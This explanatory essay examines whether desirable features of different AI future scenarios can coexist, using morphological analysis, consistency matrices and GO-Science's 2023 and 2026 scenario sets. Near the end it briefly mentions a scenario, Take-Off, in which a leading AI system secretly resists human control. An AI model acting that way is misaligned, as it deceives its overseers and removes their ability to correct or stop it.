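# Can the Best Features of Different AI Futures Coexist? Methods and Evidence

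## Composite futures and what "coexist" means

A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could go. Governments, companies and research groups write scenarios to explore what might happen, usually several at once so that no single one is mistaken for a prediction. In a scenario exercise, a team picks a few factors that matter a great deal and are hard to foresee, lists some possible values for each, and writes a story for some of the combinations. Futures researchers call such a factor a descriptor, a parameter or a critical uncertainty, and each of its possible values a state. A combination has one state for every descriptor. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for policymakers, written in this way. According to the website AI World, its two key descriptors are the pace of AI progress and how widely power over AI development is spread.

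People who compare several scenarios seldom want any of them whole, and would rather combine the fast progress of one, the careful supervision of another and the wide spread of power of a third. A future assembled this way is a composite future. The writer of a single scenario has to tell a story in which its features occur together, which tends to expose the worst conflicts between them. The features of a composite future haven't been tested this way. They may also depend on their original settings. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) use the example of atomic technology to argue that a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it emerges. If they are right, a feature such as cheap AI medicine may have different effects outside the society its scenario describes.

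### Two futures from the Foresight Institute

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, published AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios that look ahead to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them, drawing on expert interviews and several rounds of feedback. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenarios for critique and stress-testing, not as predictions.

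In the Tool AI future, powerful AI systems have little agency. They assist people and do not pursue goals on their own. These tools are meant to deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) without the dangers of building it. In this scenario, national and regional funds also own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay citizens a dividend.

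The name d/acc stands for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and a contributor to this scenario, had argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. In the d/acc future, progress in science, governance and infrastructure comes from the bottom up, and communities invest in resilience through local power grids that can disconnect when the main grid fails and local farms that supplement large-scale agriculture. Petrini and Erkers also included a drawback in the scenario: rich communities can afford several days of backup power and poor regions cannot, so a gap opens in how well places withstand shocks.

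One appealing combination is the controllable systems of the first future with the spread of power of the second. Erkers discusses how to combine the two, and the trade-off between safety and speed, on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). An exchange under the launch post is relevant to a different combination, Tool AI with AGI. A reader was surprised that nearly every interviewed expert preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term, because only one of 39 respondents to the reader's own survey had voted for a ban on AI agents. Erkers replied that the interviewees mostly saw Tool AI as an interim arrangement that would keep the option of AGI open until society had better systems for handling it, and that they might have reacted very differently to a Tool AI future "locked in forever". Combining features in sequence like this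 is much easier than having both at once.

The expert input does little to settle whether the two futures can coexist. Each scenario lists thirteen contributors, and no name is on both lists. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who contributed to the Tool AI scenario, makes a longer case for Tool AI in *Keep The Future Human*. He acknowledges there that concentration of power is a real concern, and that it is an open question whether anyone can ease it without undermining safety and security.

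### Visions as ingredients

A 2026 essay, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, goes further than AI Pathways by treating hopeful visions as "combinable ingredients" from the start. It sorts them into five clusters. In the abundance cluster, AI creates so much wealth and makes bargaining so easy that people gain more from cooperation than from conflict. Liberal pluralism lets groups pursue their own idea of a good life and gives everyone the right to leave. Waypoint futures put off permanent choices until humanity understands its values better. In a cosmic bargain, humanity agrees with more powerful AI successors to take a bounded share of the universe. In preference extrapolation, AI works out what people would want on reflection.

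Some of these combine well. Abundance could supply the material conditions for nearly any of the others, and liberal rules could govern a waypoint phase. The essay finds only a partial conflict between liberal pluralism and a centralised form of preference extrapolation. The liberal denies that any agent may settle values for everybody else, which the central AI would be doing, but if most people, on reflection, wanted a pluralist order, the AI's answer would resemble one. Treating these futures as ingredients can hide the assumptions each one brings. Abundance produces cooperation only if no single actor gains a decisive advantage before the tools for large-scale bargaining exist. Waypoint futures need institutions that keep options open without becoming permanent themselves. A future that combines the two needs both assumptions to hold.

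The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a composite worked out in much more detail. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier (the most capable models and the firms that build them). This combines restraint with widespread capability but sacrifices speed, since in the scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

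### Why three out of four may be a poor score

Giving up one feature to save the rest sounds like a modest price. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill dispute that intuition in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay that the research organisation Forethought published as part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). On many moral views, they argue, the value of a future behaves like a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Give each factor a score between 0 and 1, and the value is

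V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

When scores are multiplied, a single low one makes the whole product low. In the paper's example, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the case where each factor's score is a random draw, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The expected average of the scores is 0.5 however many factors there are, but their expected product is 2 to the power of minus N for N factors, or about 0.03 for five. With five factors, a future better than three quarters of the others has a product of 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 for a future at the 99.9th percentile. They compare this with a person whose life goes well in every respect except for severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives.

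This toy model applies only where the factors are complements, so that a lack of one spoils the others. If a little more of one good can make up for a little less of another, adding the scores is more accurate than multiplying them, and achieving three goals out of four is a good result. Even with complements, a missed goal ruins the total only if it scores close to zero, since a score of 0.5 just halves it.

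The assumption of independence matters more for composites than either of these points, because the worry is that the features are not independent. If two features trade off perfectly, so that one scores x when the other scores 1 − x, their product never exceeds 0.25 and averages 1/6 over all values of x, compared with 1/4 for independent features. If the two always rise together, their product averages 1/3. So anyone who thinks value is multiplicative has a strong reason to find out which features trade off against each other before settling on a wish list.

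### Four goals and sixteen combinations

An example with four goals is small enough to work through by hand. Each goal is the desired state of one descriptor, and each descriptor has two states. The definitions are illustrative, and other people would set the boundaries between states differently.

| Descriptor | Wanted state | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Rapid: the range of tasks that the best models can do widens greatly from year to year | Gradual: it widens slowly, over decades |
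| Oversight | Strong: bodies independent of the developers can inspect powerful systems and stop dangerous uses | Weak: developers and users in practice answer only to themselves |
| Control | Decentralised: many organisations in many countries can build, run or alter models near the frontier | Concentrated: a few firms or governments decide who can |
| AI goods | Cheap: nearly everyone can afford the goods and services that AI makes possible | Costly: only some people can |

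Four descriptors with two states each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The composite is the one that is rapid, strong, decentralised and cheap. Tool AI is the obvious source for the second goal and d/acc for the third. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that the heads of AI companies tend to describe success as cured diseases, solved energy and general prosperity, which is close to cheap abundance. The companies are already racing for rapid growth.

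### What could go wrong between two states

Morphological analysis lists all the combinations of states and removes those that contain an incompatible pair. Tom Ritchey, a specialist in the method, distinguishes three kinds of incompatibility in *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), and they call for very different responses.

A contradiction in terms comes from the definitions alone. In the exercise by Özcan and colleagues, as AI World describes it, rapid progress means progress towards autonomous, general-purpose AI. That definition rules out a fast-moving Tool AI future, since Tool AI means deliberately not building such systems. The table above avoids the contradiction because it defines pace by the range of tasks that models can do, whether as tools or as agents. Whether tools can advance that fast can then be investigated. Similarly, if "strong" oversight meant that one authority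 decides who may build AI, it would exclude decentralised control by definition. Ritchey counts this kind of clarification among the method's benefits, because badly defined concepts show up quickly when people have to compare them with one another.

A conflict of fact arises when two states are compatible by definition but, as far as anyone can judge, could not exist together in practice. *Mapping Positive Visions* gives an example relevant to the four goals: pluralism needs distributed access to capable AI, but that access also makes misuse easier. The problem is most acute with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. An inspector can order a company to switch off a service, but has no comparable way to recall a file from thousands of private computers. Strong oversight and decentralised control are therefore hard to combine, though not contradictory,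 and better defensive technology or new methods of inspection could make them easier to combine.

The remaining kind is a clash of values, in which two states could coexist but someone finds the combination unacceptable. A person who thinks that no government should ever inspect private software will rule out every combination that includes strong oversight. Ritchey wants analysts to use such exclusions with care and to label them clearly. Without the label, a reader with other values would mistake a preference for an impossibility. But a disagreement labelled as a clash of values may also turn out to be about facts. *Mapping Positive Visions* suggests that much apparent disagreement about which future to want comes from underlying questions of fact, such as whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage. People who fear catastrophic misuse accept more concentrated power, while people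 who fear a permanent lock-in of one group's values accept more disorder, and new evidence could change the views of both groups.

Ritchey's judgments are about whether two states can coexist, not about cause or direction. Two states may be compatible without supporting each other. Because the judgments concern pairs, a combination can fail as a whole even when every pair in it passes.

### Now or lasting, possible or likely

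A combination of features can exist briefly without being stable. *Mapping Positive Visions* argues that the popular picture in which AI cures cancer and leaves everything else alone is probably unstable, because someone would push AI further. Pluralism could also decay without any coercion if some ways of life outcompete the rest. Stability is hard to guarantee because a rule against permanent rules must itself be permanent. The essay's partial answer is a rule that is very hard to amend, like a constitution, but the harder it is to amend, the closer it comes to lock-in. It therefore matters whether someone wants all four goals to be met in one particular year or wants a state of affairs that sustains itself.

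Some futures would be stable if humanity reached them, but there is no obvious way to get there. According to the essay, most positive visions describe a destination and leave out the dangerous period before it, when AI is taking over AI research, the tools for coordination are unfinished and it is unsettled who will hold power. A final struggle for advantage during that period could ruin any of the five visions. The order of events also matters. Strong oversight and decentralised control might coexist comfortably once good inspection tools exist. But if rapid growth gives one company an unassailable lead first, it may be too late to spread control by the time the tools arrive.

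A composite future can be possible without being likely. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, although they wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Several of the same people then wrote *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call a recommendation, a story of what should happen that is "plausible enough to aim for". Foresight separated possibility from probability by writing its two scenarios as plausible stories and putting questions about their milestones to the forecasting platform Metaculus. Moorhouse and MacAskill deliberately define feasibility in terms of probability, with their "best feasible future" being the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose each of the four goals had an even chance of being met and none affected the others. All four could coexist, but the probability that they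 would is one in sixteen.

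## Consistency matrices and morphological analysis

With only sixteen combinations, a patient reader could go down the list and cross out whatever looks impossible. Ten descriptors with four states each already give about a million combinations, too many for anyone to read. Morphological analysis replaces most of that reading with judgments about pairs of states. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the descriptors and write out the states of each.
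2. Multiply the numbers of states together, which gives the number of combinations.
3. Take every pair of states that belong to different descriptors and decide whether the two can coexist. The table that holds these verdicts is the consistency matrix.
4. Delete every combination that contains a rejected pair.

The method saves work in step 3. If n descriptors have two states each, they form 2ⁿ combinations. There are only n(n−1)/2 pairs of descriptors, each with four pairs of states, so a full matrix takes 2n(n−1) judgments. Twenty descriptors need 760 judgments and form more than a million combinations. The four goals need 24 judgments and form only 16 combinations, so the method saves no work there, though pairs are still easier to think about than sets of four. The gap widens with more states per descriptor. Ritchey mentions a case of seven descriptors with six states each, which form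 279,936 combinations. The matrix for them needs 756 judgments.

Ritchey reports that the deletions in step 4 can remove 90% or even 99% of a typical set of combinations. This doesn't take many rejections, because a combination of seven descriptors contains 21 pairs and one bad pair is enough to delete it. If raters rejected one pair in ten at random, a combination would survive with probability 0.9²¹, or about 11%. By the same calculation, a group that wrongly rejected a tenth of the pairs would lose about nine in ten of the sound combinations.

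### From telescopes to scenarios

Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes the early examples. In 1948 Zwicky listed the possible attributes of a telescope, such as its recording device and the way its parts reflect or refract light, and proposed to study every combination of them. A table from 1962 uses six descriptors to cover 576 theoretically possible propulsion systems. Zwicky wanted to discard the impossible designs while staying alert for strange ones that nobody had thought of. The second aim also applies to composite futures, since the remaining combinations may include some that no scenario writer has proposed.

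Ritchey (2009), in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis*, describes how the Swedish Defence Research Agency adopted the method. In the early 1990s, a team there began modelling problems that resist meaningful measurement, before it learned of Zwicky's work. In 1995 the agency developed software that let users fix one or more states and see which states of the other descriptors remained possible. The Swedish Armed Forces used such a model to match weapons to tactical situations. Applied to the four goals, the same approach could show whether "decentralised" remains possible once "rapid" and "strong" are fixed. The UK government and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, have screened combinations for AI scenarios in a similar way.

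### Grades instead of yes and no

Zwicky worked by hand and used only two ratings, possible or impossible. Software made finer scales practical. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, finds that three grades are enough for most problems: a good fit, possible but borderline, and impossible. Finer scales are justified only where raters know enough to tell the grades apart.

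German scenario practice, which goes back to the Battelle Institute in Frankfurt, uses more grades. *Methods of Future and Scenario Analysis* (Kosow and Gaßner, 2008) describes a common scale from 5, for states that strongly support each other, to 1, for states in complete opposition. Analysts add up the ratings of all pairs in a combination and rank the combinations by their totals.

Ranking combinations by their total ratings alone can put one that contains a completely opposed pair ahead of one that doesn't. Kosow and Gaßner reproduce a sample matrix with four factors and two values each, the same size as the matrix for the four goals. One of its 24 ratings is a 1, which marks a pair in complete opposition. A combination that contains this pair can still total 19, while another with no such pair totals only 16. Kosow and Gaßner note that analysts can also exclude combinations with such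 a pair outright.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, object that the strict rule can throw away an interesting combination because of one perceived inconsistency. They rate pairs from −3 to 3 and take the average, so several good pairs can make up for a bad one. A fast algorithm scores every combination and keeps the best thousand or ten thousand. A second procedure then looks for the smallest group of these that includes every state at least once, so that the final scenarios differ from one another. For raters who want one contradiction to rule out a combination, Seeve and Vilkkumaa suggest a rating of minus infinity.

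The right rule depends on what the lowest grade means. If it marks a contradiction, a single pair with that grade rules out the whole combination, however consistent the other pairs are. Averaging the grades is reasonable if the lowest one only means that raters find a pair unlikely.

### A thousand years in two matrices

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) uses graded ratings and two matrices to develop self-consistent pictures of human technology a thousand years from now. These are meant to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets.

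The first had three descriptors: the economy (scarcity or plenty), politics (rule by one, by few, by all or by none) and society (hierarchical or distributed). These form 16 combinations and 20 pairs. The team rated the consistency of each pair from 0 (none) to 3 (high) and kept those rated 2 or 3. This removed eight pairs, including rule by one with a distributed society. Only three combinations contained no removed pairs. Two have scarcity and a hierarchical society, one with rule by one and the other with rule by few. The third has plenty, rule by all and a distributed society.

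The second matrix described technology with five descriptors, such as how far it overlaps with the biosphere and whether it evolves or follows a design. Their possible values form 360 combinations and 113 pairs. This time the team kept only pairs rated 3, which removed 50 pairs and left 11 combinations.

Before rating the pairs, the team had the language model Claude write short arguments for and against the consistency of each one. This saved considerable time but produced some wrong assessments, and people made the final ratings. *Improving Scenario-Technique by a Semiautomatized Consistency Assessment* instead proposes using neural networks to do part of the rating by pattern recognition.

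To join the two matrices, the team paired the 3 combinations that survived one with the 11 that survived the other, described each of the 33 results as a whole society, and accepted or rejected it. This differed from the earlier steps, which rated pairs of states. The team could have continued that way by rating the 136 pairs that link the two matrices. Sixteen of the 33 societies passed, and grouping similar technologies left ten scenarios from an initial 5,760 combinations.

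### The four goals in a matrix

The matrix below uses the same scale of 0 to 3 for the four goals. The ratings are invented for illustration.

| | Rapid | Gradual | Strong | Weak | Decentralised | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 3 | | | | |
| Weak | 3 | 3 | | | | |
| Decentralised | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | | |
| Concentrated | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | | |
| Cheap | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
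| Costly | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A consistency matrix needs only half a table, because the empty cells would repeat pairs or compare a descriptor with itself. Methods that score how one state promotes or hinders another, such as cross-impact balances, need both halves.

If the raters keep every pair rated 2 or 3, only strong oversight with decentralised control fails. This eliminates four of the sixteen combinations, including the composite, because pace and price can still vary freely. If the raters keep only pairs rated 3, seven pairs fail and two combinations remain. Both have gradual progress, concentrated control and costly goods, and they differ only in oversight. Raising the cutoff by one point therefore reduces the number of remaining combinations from twelve to two. Haqq-Misra and colleagues used a different cutoff for each of their two matrices, so a pair rated 2 was kept in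 one and rejected in the other.

All four cells pairing oversight with the price of AI goods contain a 3. Ritchey wants raters to ask, before they rate a block, whether the two descriptors constrain each other *directly*, and to leave the block blank if they do so only through another descriptor. Strict oversight might raise prices by limiting the number of suppliers, but that effect works through control, and the cells for control already account for it. Counting it again over-constrains the model and rules out possible futures. According to Ritchey, newcomers easily make this mistake because they look for incompatibilities in every block.

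### Three goals that fit only in pairs

Another rater might raise the 1 to a 2. Strong oversight and decentralised control could coexist if progress were gradual, since inspectors would have years to build the staff and tools to check many developers. Rapid progress and strong oversight could coexist if there were only a few firms to watch. Rapid progress and decentralised control could coexist if oversight were weak. With the 2, every pair would pass and all sixteen combinations would survive, including the composite.

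But these assumptions rule out the composite, because each pair of goals is possible only if the third fails. Rapid progress with strong oversight requires concentrated control, rapid progress with decentralised control requires weak oversight, and strong oversight with decentralised control requires gradual progress.

A consistency matrix rates pairs, so it cannot record a conflict that arises only when all three goals are combined. To remove the two combinations that contain all three, the raters would have to reject one of the three pairs, which would also remove two sound combinations. For instance, rejecting the pair of strong oversight and decentralised control would also remove the gradual futures in which the two coexist.

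The difficulty is general because raters pass a pair if they judge that both states can hold in at least one arrangement of the other descriptors. Different pairs may rely on different arrangements, and the method doesn't check that these arrangements agree. A combination is jointly consistent only if all its states hold in the same arrangement. Joint consistency therefore guarantees that every pair is consistent, but not the reverse.

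Pairwise consistency does not guarantee joint consistency in evolutionary biology either. *A Third Strike Against Perfect Phylogeny* (van Iersel et al., 2019) includes an example from the 1970s with five species and three genetic characters. Any two of the characters fit a perfect phylogeny, a family tree in which each variant of a character arises only once, but no such tree fits all three.

Mathematicians have worked out when pairs are enough. *A polynomial-time algorithm for median-closed semilinear constraints* (2018) restates a theorem that gives a usable test. Take any three permitted combinations and build a new one by majority vote, descriptor by descriptor. If the result is always a permitted combination too, verdicts on pairs capture the whole set exactly. The three goals fail this test:

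| | Pace | Oversight | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Rapid | Strong | Concentrated |
| Permitted | Rapid | Weak | Decentralised |
| Permitted | Gradual | Strong | Decentralised |
| Majority | Rapid | Strong | Decentralised |

Each of the first three rows is a future the rater had in mind when passing a pair, but the majority row is a future that cannot exist.

The test requires a list of the permitted combinations, which is what the analysts were trying to find. Even with that list, it can be hard to decide whether verdicts on pairs can reproduce it. An efficient procedure exists when every descriptor has two states. For three or more states, Gottlob (2011) proves in *On Minimal Constraint Networks* that no efficient procedure can work in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

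Gottlob also gives a small example showing that two values can be compatible with each other and still not occur together in any complete solution. It has four variables, and seven pairs of values are allowed for the first two, but only four of those pairs occur in a complete solution. In one of the other three, the first variable requires the third to be 2, while the second requires it to be 1. Step 4 would catch this because it checks every pair in a combination, but someone who looked up a single cell would miss the conflict.

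### What it costs to check triples

The obvious fix is to rate triples of states as well as pairs. With n two-state descriptors, there are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 sets of three descriptors, and each set has eight possible triples of states.

| Two-state descriptors | Combinations | Pair judgments | Triple judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 9 | 512 | 144 | 672 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 264 | 1,760 |
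| 20 | 1,048,576 | 760 | 9,120 |

Rating triples saves no work for up to nine descriptors, because there are fewer whole combinations to read than triples to rate. Somewhere beyond that, reading every combination becomes impractical and rating triples takes less work, though four goals can conflict even when every triple among them passes. Checking a single composite takes far fewer judgments. The wish list with four goals contains six pairs and four triples, so eleven judgments, including one on the whole list, cover every way its goals could clash.

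Analysts who already suspect a three-way conflict can also merge two descriptors. If oversight and control become one descriptor with four states, such as "strong and decentralised" and "strong and concentrated", the three-way conflict becomes a conflict between two states, "strong and decentralised" and "rapid". Rejecting that pair deletes exactly the two bad combinations. The new matrix has only 20 cells, but most of them require a judgement about three goals at once, which the pairwise method was meant to avoid. Haqq-Misra and colleagues did something close to this on a larger scale when they matched complete political orders with complete technologies. Their whole-society check rejected 17 of 33 matches, but they had not rated any pairs across the two matrices, so it's unclear how many of the 17 were conflicts that pair ratings would have missed.

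### Impossible, unlikely or unwelcome

A deleted combination looks the same whether the raters found it contradictory, thought it unlikely or disliked it. The definitions in use contribute to this by grouping unlikely combinations with impossible ones. Ritchey counts a pair as empirically incompatible if it is impossible or highly improbable, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues removed futures with unlikely qualities along with impossible ones.

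Their results suggest that they ruled out many combinations as implausible rather than impossible. No combination of plenty with rule by one or by few survived, although it isn't hard to imagine a few owners of automated factories supplying everyone cheaply. Ritchey also observes that models of the distant future often keep a large share of their combinations, because so little can be ruled out with confidence that far ahead. But the technology matrix kept only 3% of its combinations for a date a thousand years away.

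The remedy is to record why each pair was rejected, so that a later reader can reconsider it. Ritchey asks raters to do this while they still remember, to mark whether each reason is logical, factual or normative, and to use extra labels such as "possible, but unrealistically expensive". In a Swedish model of fire services' readiness for chemical accidents, the fire chiefs rejected specialised equipment without training because they thought it bad policy, though they agreed it was possible. Factual judgments can go out of date. Ritchey's example is that nobody can prevent earthquakes *yet*. A rejection of strong oversight with decentralised control is also provisional if it depends on how poor today's inspection tools are. The objection still applies to exercises that publish only their final scenarios.

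### Words and the missing middle

The results also depend on how people word the states. A Swedish study of bomb shelters in the 1990s had one descriptor for where to build and another for policy, and the state "only largest cities" in the first contradicted "all get same shelter quality" in the second by definition. Ritchey defends keeping such contradictions in a model, because the two descriptors came from different sources (a feasibility study and a government programme) and the contradiction showed that the sources conflicted.

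Rating the pairs exposes vague wording, and Ritchey wants an impartial outsider to lead the discussion. Neither helps when a definition is clear but someone else would have chosen a different one. If strong oversight means that inspectors can stop *most* dangerous uses, it may well coexist with decentralised control. If it means that they can stop every one, a single copy of an open-weight model on a private computer is enough to make the pair inconsistent. A team can rate the pair under both definitions and report whether the verdict on the composite changes, which takes little work when only a few states are in dispute.

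Two-state descriptors make the problem worse because they push every case to one end. In Ritchey's experience, when descriptors run from low to high, the rejected pairs gather in the corners where one extreme meets another, with a band of possible pairs between them. With only two states per descriptor, the matrix has corners but no band. Ritchey suggests starting with more states than seem necessary. Raters can merge neighbouring states that they treat alike throughout the matrix, and they should split any state that is too broad to rate.

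A middle state for control might be "shared", meaning that a dozen or so organisations in several countries can build models near the frontier. With four goals, adding this state raises the number of combinations from 16 to 24 and the number of pair judgments from 24 to 30. Giving every descriptor a third state would raise them to 81 and 54. The middle state may also ease the three-way conflict, since inspectors who could not keep up with thousands of developers might be able to keep up with twelve. The person who chose the goals would then have to decide whether a dozen organisations are enough to count as decentralised.

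## AI scenario exercises that screened combinations

Two organisations, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) and the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind *Advanced AI*, have screened combinations of AI futures and published enough of their working for others to check it. Each began with every combination of its descriptors and finished with five scenarios. If a composite future is missing from both sets, whether that counts against it depends on why it was left out. The raters may have judged it impossible, but it may also have lost a vote, or the organisers may have thought it less useful to policymakers than a future that goes wrong.

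### Thirty-two combinations and a vote

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) reports an exercise that the office ran quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. The team grouped 27 initial uncertainties into five descriptors and wrote two extreme but plausible 2030 outcomes for each.

| Descriptor | Low end | High end |
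|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement; systems answer requests under human oversight | Early AGI, which acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals |
| Access | Big companies own most models and control who uses them | Start-ups and open-source developers compete; people run models locally; each model takes less money and computing power |
| Safety | Safety work lags behind; some critical systems rely on AI anyway | Safety work keeps pace; models follow widely accepted values |
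| Use | AI plays a smaller part in daily life, and the public is wary | AI is part of many daily routines, and the public is positive |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Five descriptors with two ends each give 32 combinations. The GO-Science team compared every end with every other and removed the combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Expert votes then helped the team pick five that were diverse and interesting. GO-Science acknowledges that two ends per descriptor are unrealistic. The writers then restored some of the detail and scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

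| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Among these descriptors, capability roughly corresponds to the goal of pace, safety to oversight, and access to control. The match between safety and oversight is loose because a high safety score means that AI behaves well, regardless of who or what makes it do so. No descriptor covers the fourth goal, cheap goods.

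GO-Science's account of its method gives the states that experts found most coherent with each end of each descriptor, but it doesn't list the 19 combinations that the team removed. The experts matched open access with lower capability, because small developers catch up when the frontier slows down, and with less safety, because scattered developers are harder to regulate. They matched controlled access with higher capability, higher use and higher cooperation. Big firms can afford more computing power and are better at getting people to adopt a technology, and governments find it easier to cooperate over systems that few people hold.

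These judgments count against every pair of wish-list goals they cover, because they associate higher capability with controlled access and less safety, and open access with less safety. But tending against a pair is much weaker than rejecting it. Unpredictable Advanced AI has the top score for both capability and access, so the team cannot have ruled that pair out. AI Disrupts the Workforce and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge both combine high capability with high safety. Open access with high safety is the only one of these pairs missing from the final five, and it may have been among the other eight survivors.

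Unpredictable Advanced AI also uses a story to explain how features that tend not to occur together could do so. To explain why open-source developers reach the frontier first, the scenario has several well-known researchers leave the big labs because they are worried about concentrated power. Open-source developers then find a way to link narrow systems into capable agents using less computing power, and the big labs take a few weeks to catch up. The combination depends on an unlikely event, but that does not make it incoherent.

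The experts' preferences among pairs also conflict. They favored pairing controlled access with higher capability and with higher cooperation, but higher capability with lower cooperation, since countries may race to build powerful systems. Any scenario therefore has to go against at least one of these preferences, and the published judgments don't indicate which is weakest.

### A correlation from five scenarios

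Across the five scenarios, the correlation between the access and safety scores is about −0.94, where −1 means that one score falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The correlation between capability and safety is only about −0.24. For several reasons, these figures are not good evidence that openness is very bad for safety in the real world or that speed hardly matters.

The correlation between access and safety rests on only five scenarios. The access scores are all either 1 or 5, and the whole correlation comes from the two scenarios with a 5 also being the least safe. If the two 5s were assigned at random, this would happen one time in ten. The experts also chose these five from 13 scenarios, which allow 1,287 possible sets of five, and they wanted variety rather than a representative sample. Adding a single scenario with a 5 for both access and safety would weaken the correlation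 from −0.94 to −0.56.

The scores are also opinions, and they come from the same exercise in which experts said that open access goes with less safety. A strong correlation between the access and safety scores may only repeat that view. The experts matched open access with lower capability too, but the correlation between the access and capability scores across the five scenarios is slightly positive, at about 0.22.

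The rules of the exercise matter even more. GO-Science left out any new action by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios. It also deliberately excluded largely favourable futures, because most of the experts thought that good outcomes would need government intervention. These choices are reasonable for a stress test, but a future in which AI is both open and safe is a favourable one, and it would probably need government action. GO-Science suggests that where capable open models exist, effective laws may have to cover anyone who adapts or uses them. By leaving out new laws of that kind, at least from the UK, the exercise removed one of the main ways in which AI could be both open and safe.

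In an exercise it calls backcasting, GO-Science invites officials to write a short story of a preferred 2030, which can draw on elements of the five scenarios, and then work backwards to the present to find the steps that lead there. It says people will disagree about the best future on three questions: how open models should be, how fast AI should change and who should benefit. The instructions include no step for checking that the parts of the preferred future can coexist before officials plan the route to it. The 13 combinations that survived the screening would have been a good starting point.

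People in a small public exercise were less eager to have everything. The research company Thinks showed the five scenarios to 32 members of the public, who each attended two workshops. They agreed that safety came first and would accept less capable AI for it. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints. Some would have relaxed its safety and constraints a little to get more benefit, while others wanted to begin with safety and move slowly towards more capable and more widely used systems. The organisers had told them that all five scenarios focused on problems, so their preference for AI Disappoints is weak evidence of what they would have thought of a good future with fast progress.

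### The 2026 update

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, replaces the whole set. Labour displacement, formerly part of "use", becomes a sixth descriptor. "Safety" is now "security", "access" is "distribution and model access", and "use" is "adoption". The scores below come from the headings of the five stories.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
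|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scale is relative, so a capability score of 1 still means systems far better than those of 2026, and a security score of 5 allows some malicious use. An annex gives Slow Burn a distribution score of 2 instead of 3.

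Six descriptors, each with two ends, form 64 combinations. GO-Science says it used the same method for the update as before, but the elimination and vote it describes were for the original set. For the update, it reports a review of the descriptors, new research, expert workshops and peer review. The new scenarios are therefore revisions of screened scenarios, apart from Augmented Growth, which was added to balance risks with opportunities.

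The correlation between openness (distribution) and safety (security) has weakened from −0.94 to about −0.18, or −0.26 with the annex's score for Slow Burn. Most of the change comes from one scenario, Take-Off, which GO-Science created by merging Unpredictable Advanced AI into Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. GO-Science cut the scenario's safety score from 4 to 1 to reflect a story in which a leading system secretly resists human control, so the set now includes a future that is both concentrated and unsafe. If Take-Off had kept its 4, the correlation would be about −0.65. Capability and security correlate at about −0.33, close to the earlier figure.

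Some judgments about coherence also changed. The table compares the states that GO-Science listed as going together in each exercise, using the 2023 names.

| State | Went with, in 2023 | Goes with, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower capability | Open access, less safety | Open access, more safety |
| Higher capability | Controlled access, less safety, lower cooperation | Controlled access, less safety, lower cooperation |
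| Open access | Lower capability, less safety | Lower capability, less safety, lower cooperation |
| More safety | Higher use, higher cooperation | Higher use, higher cooperation |
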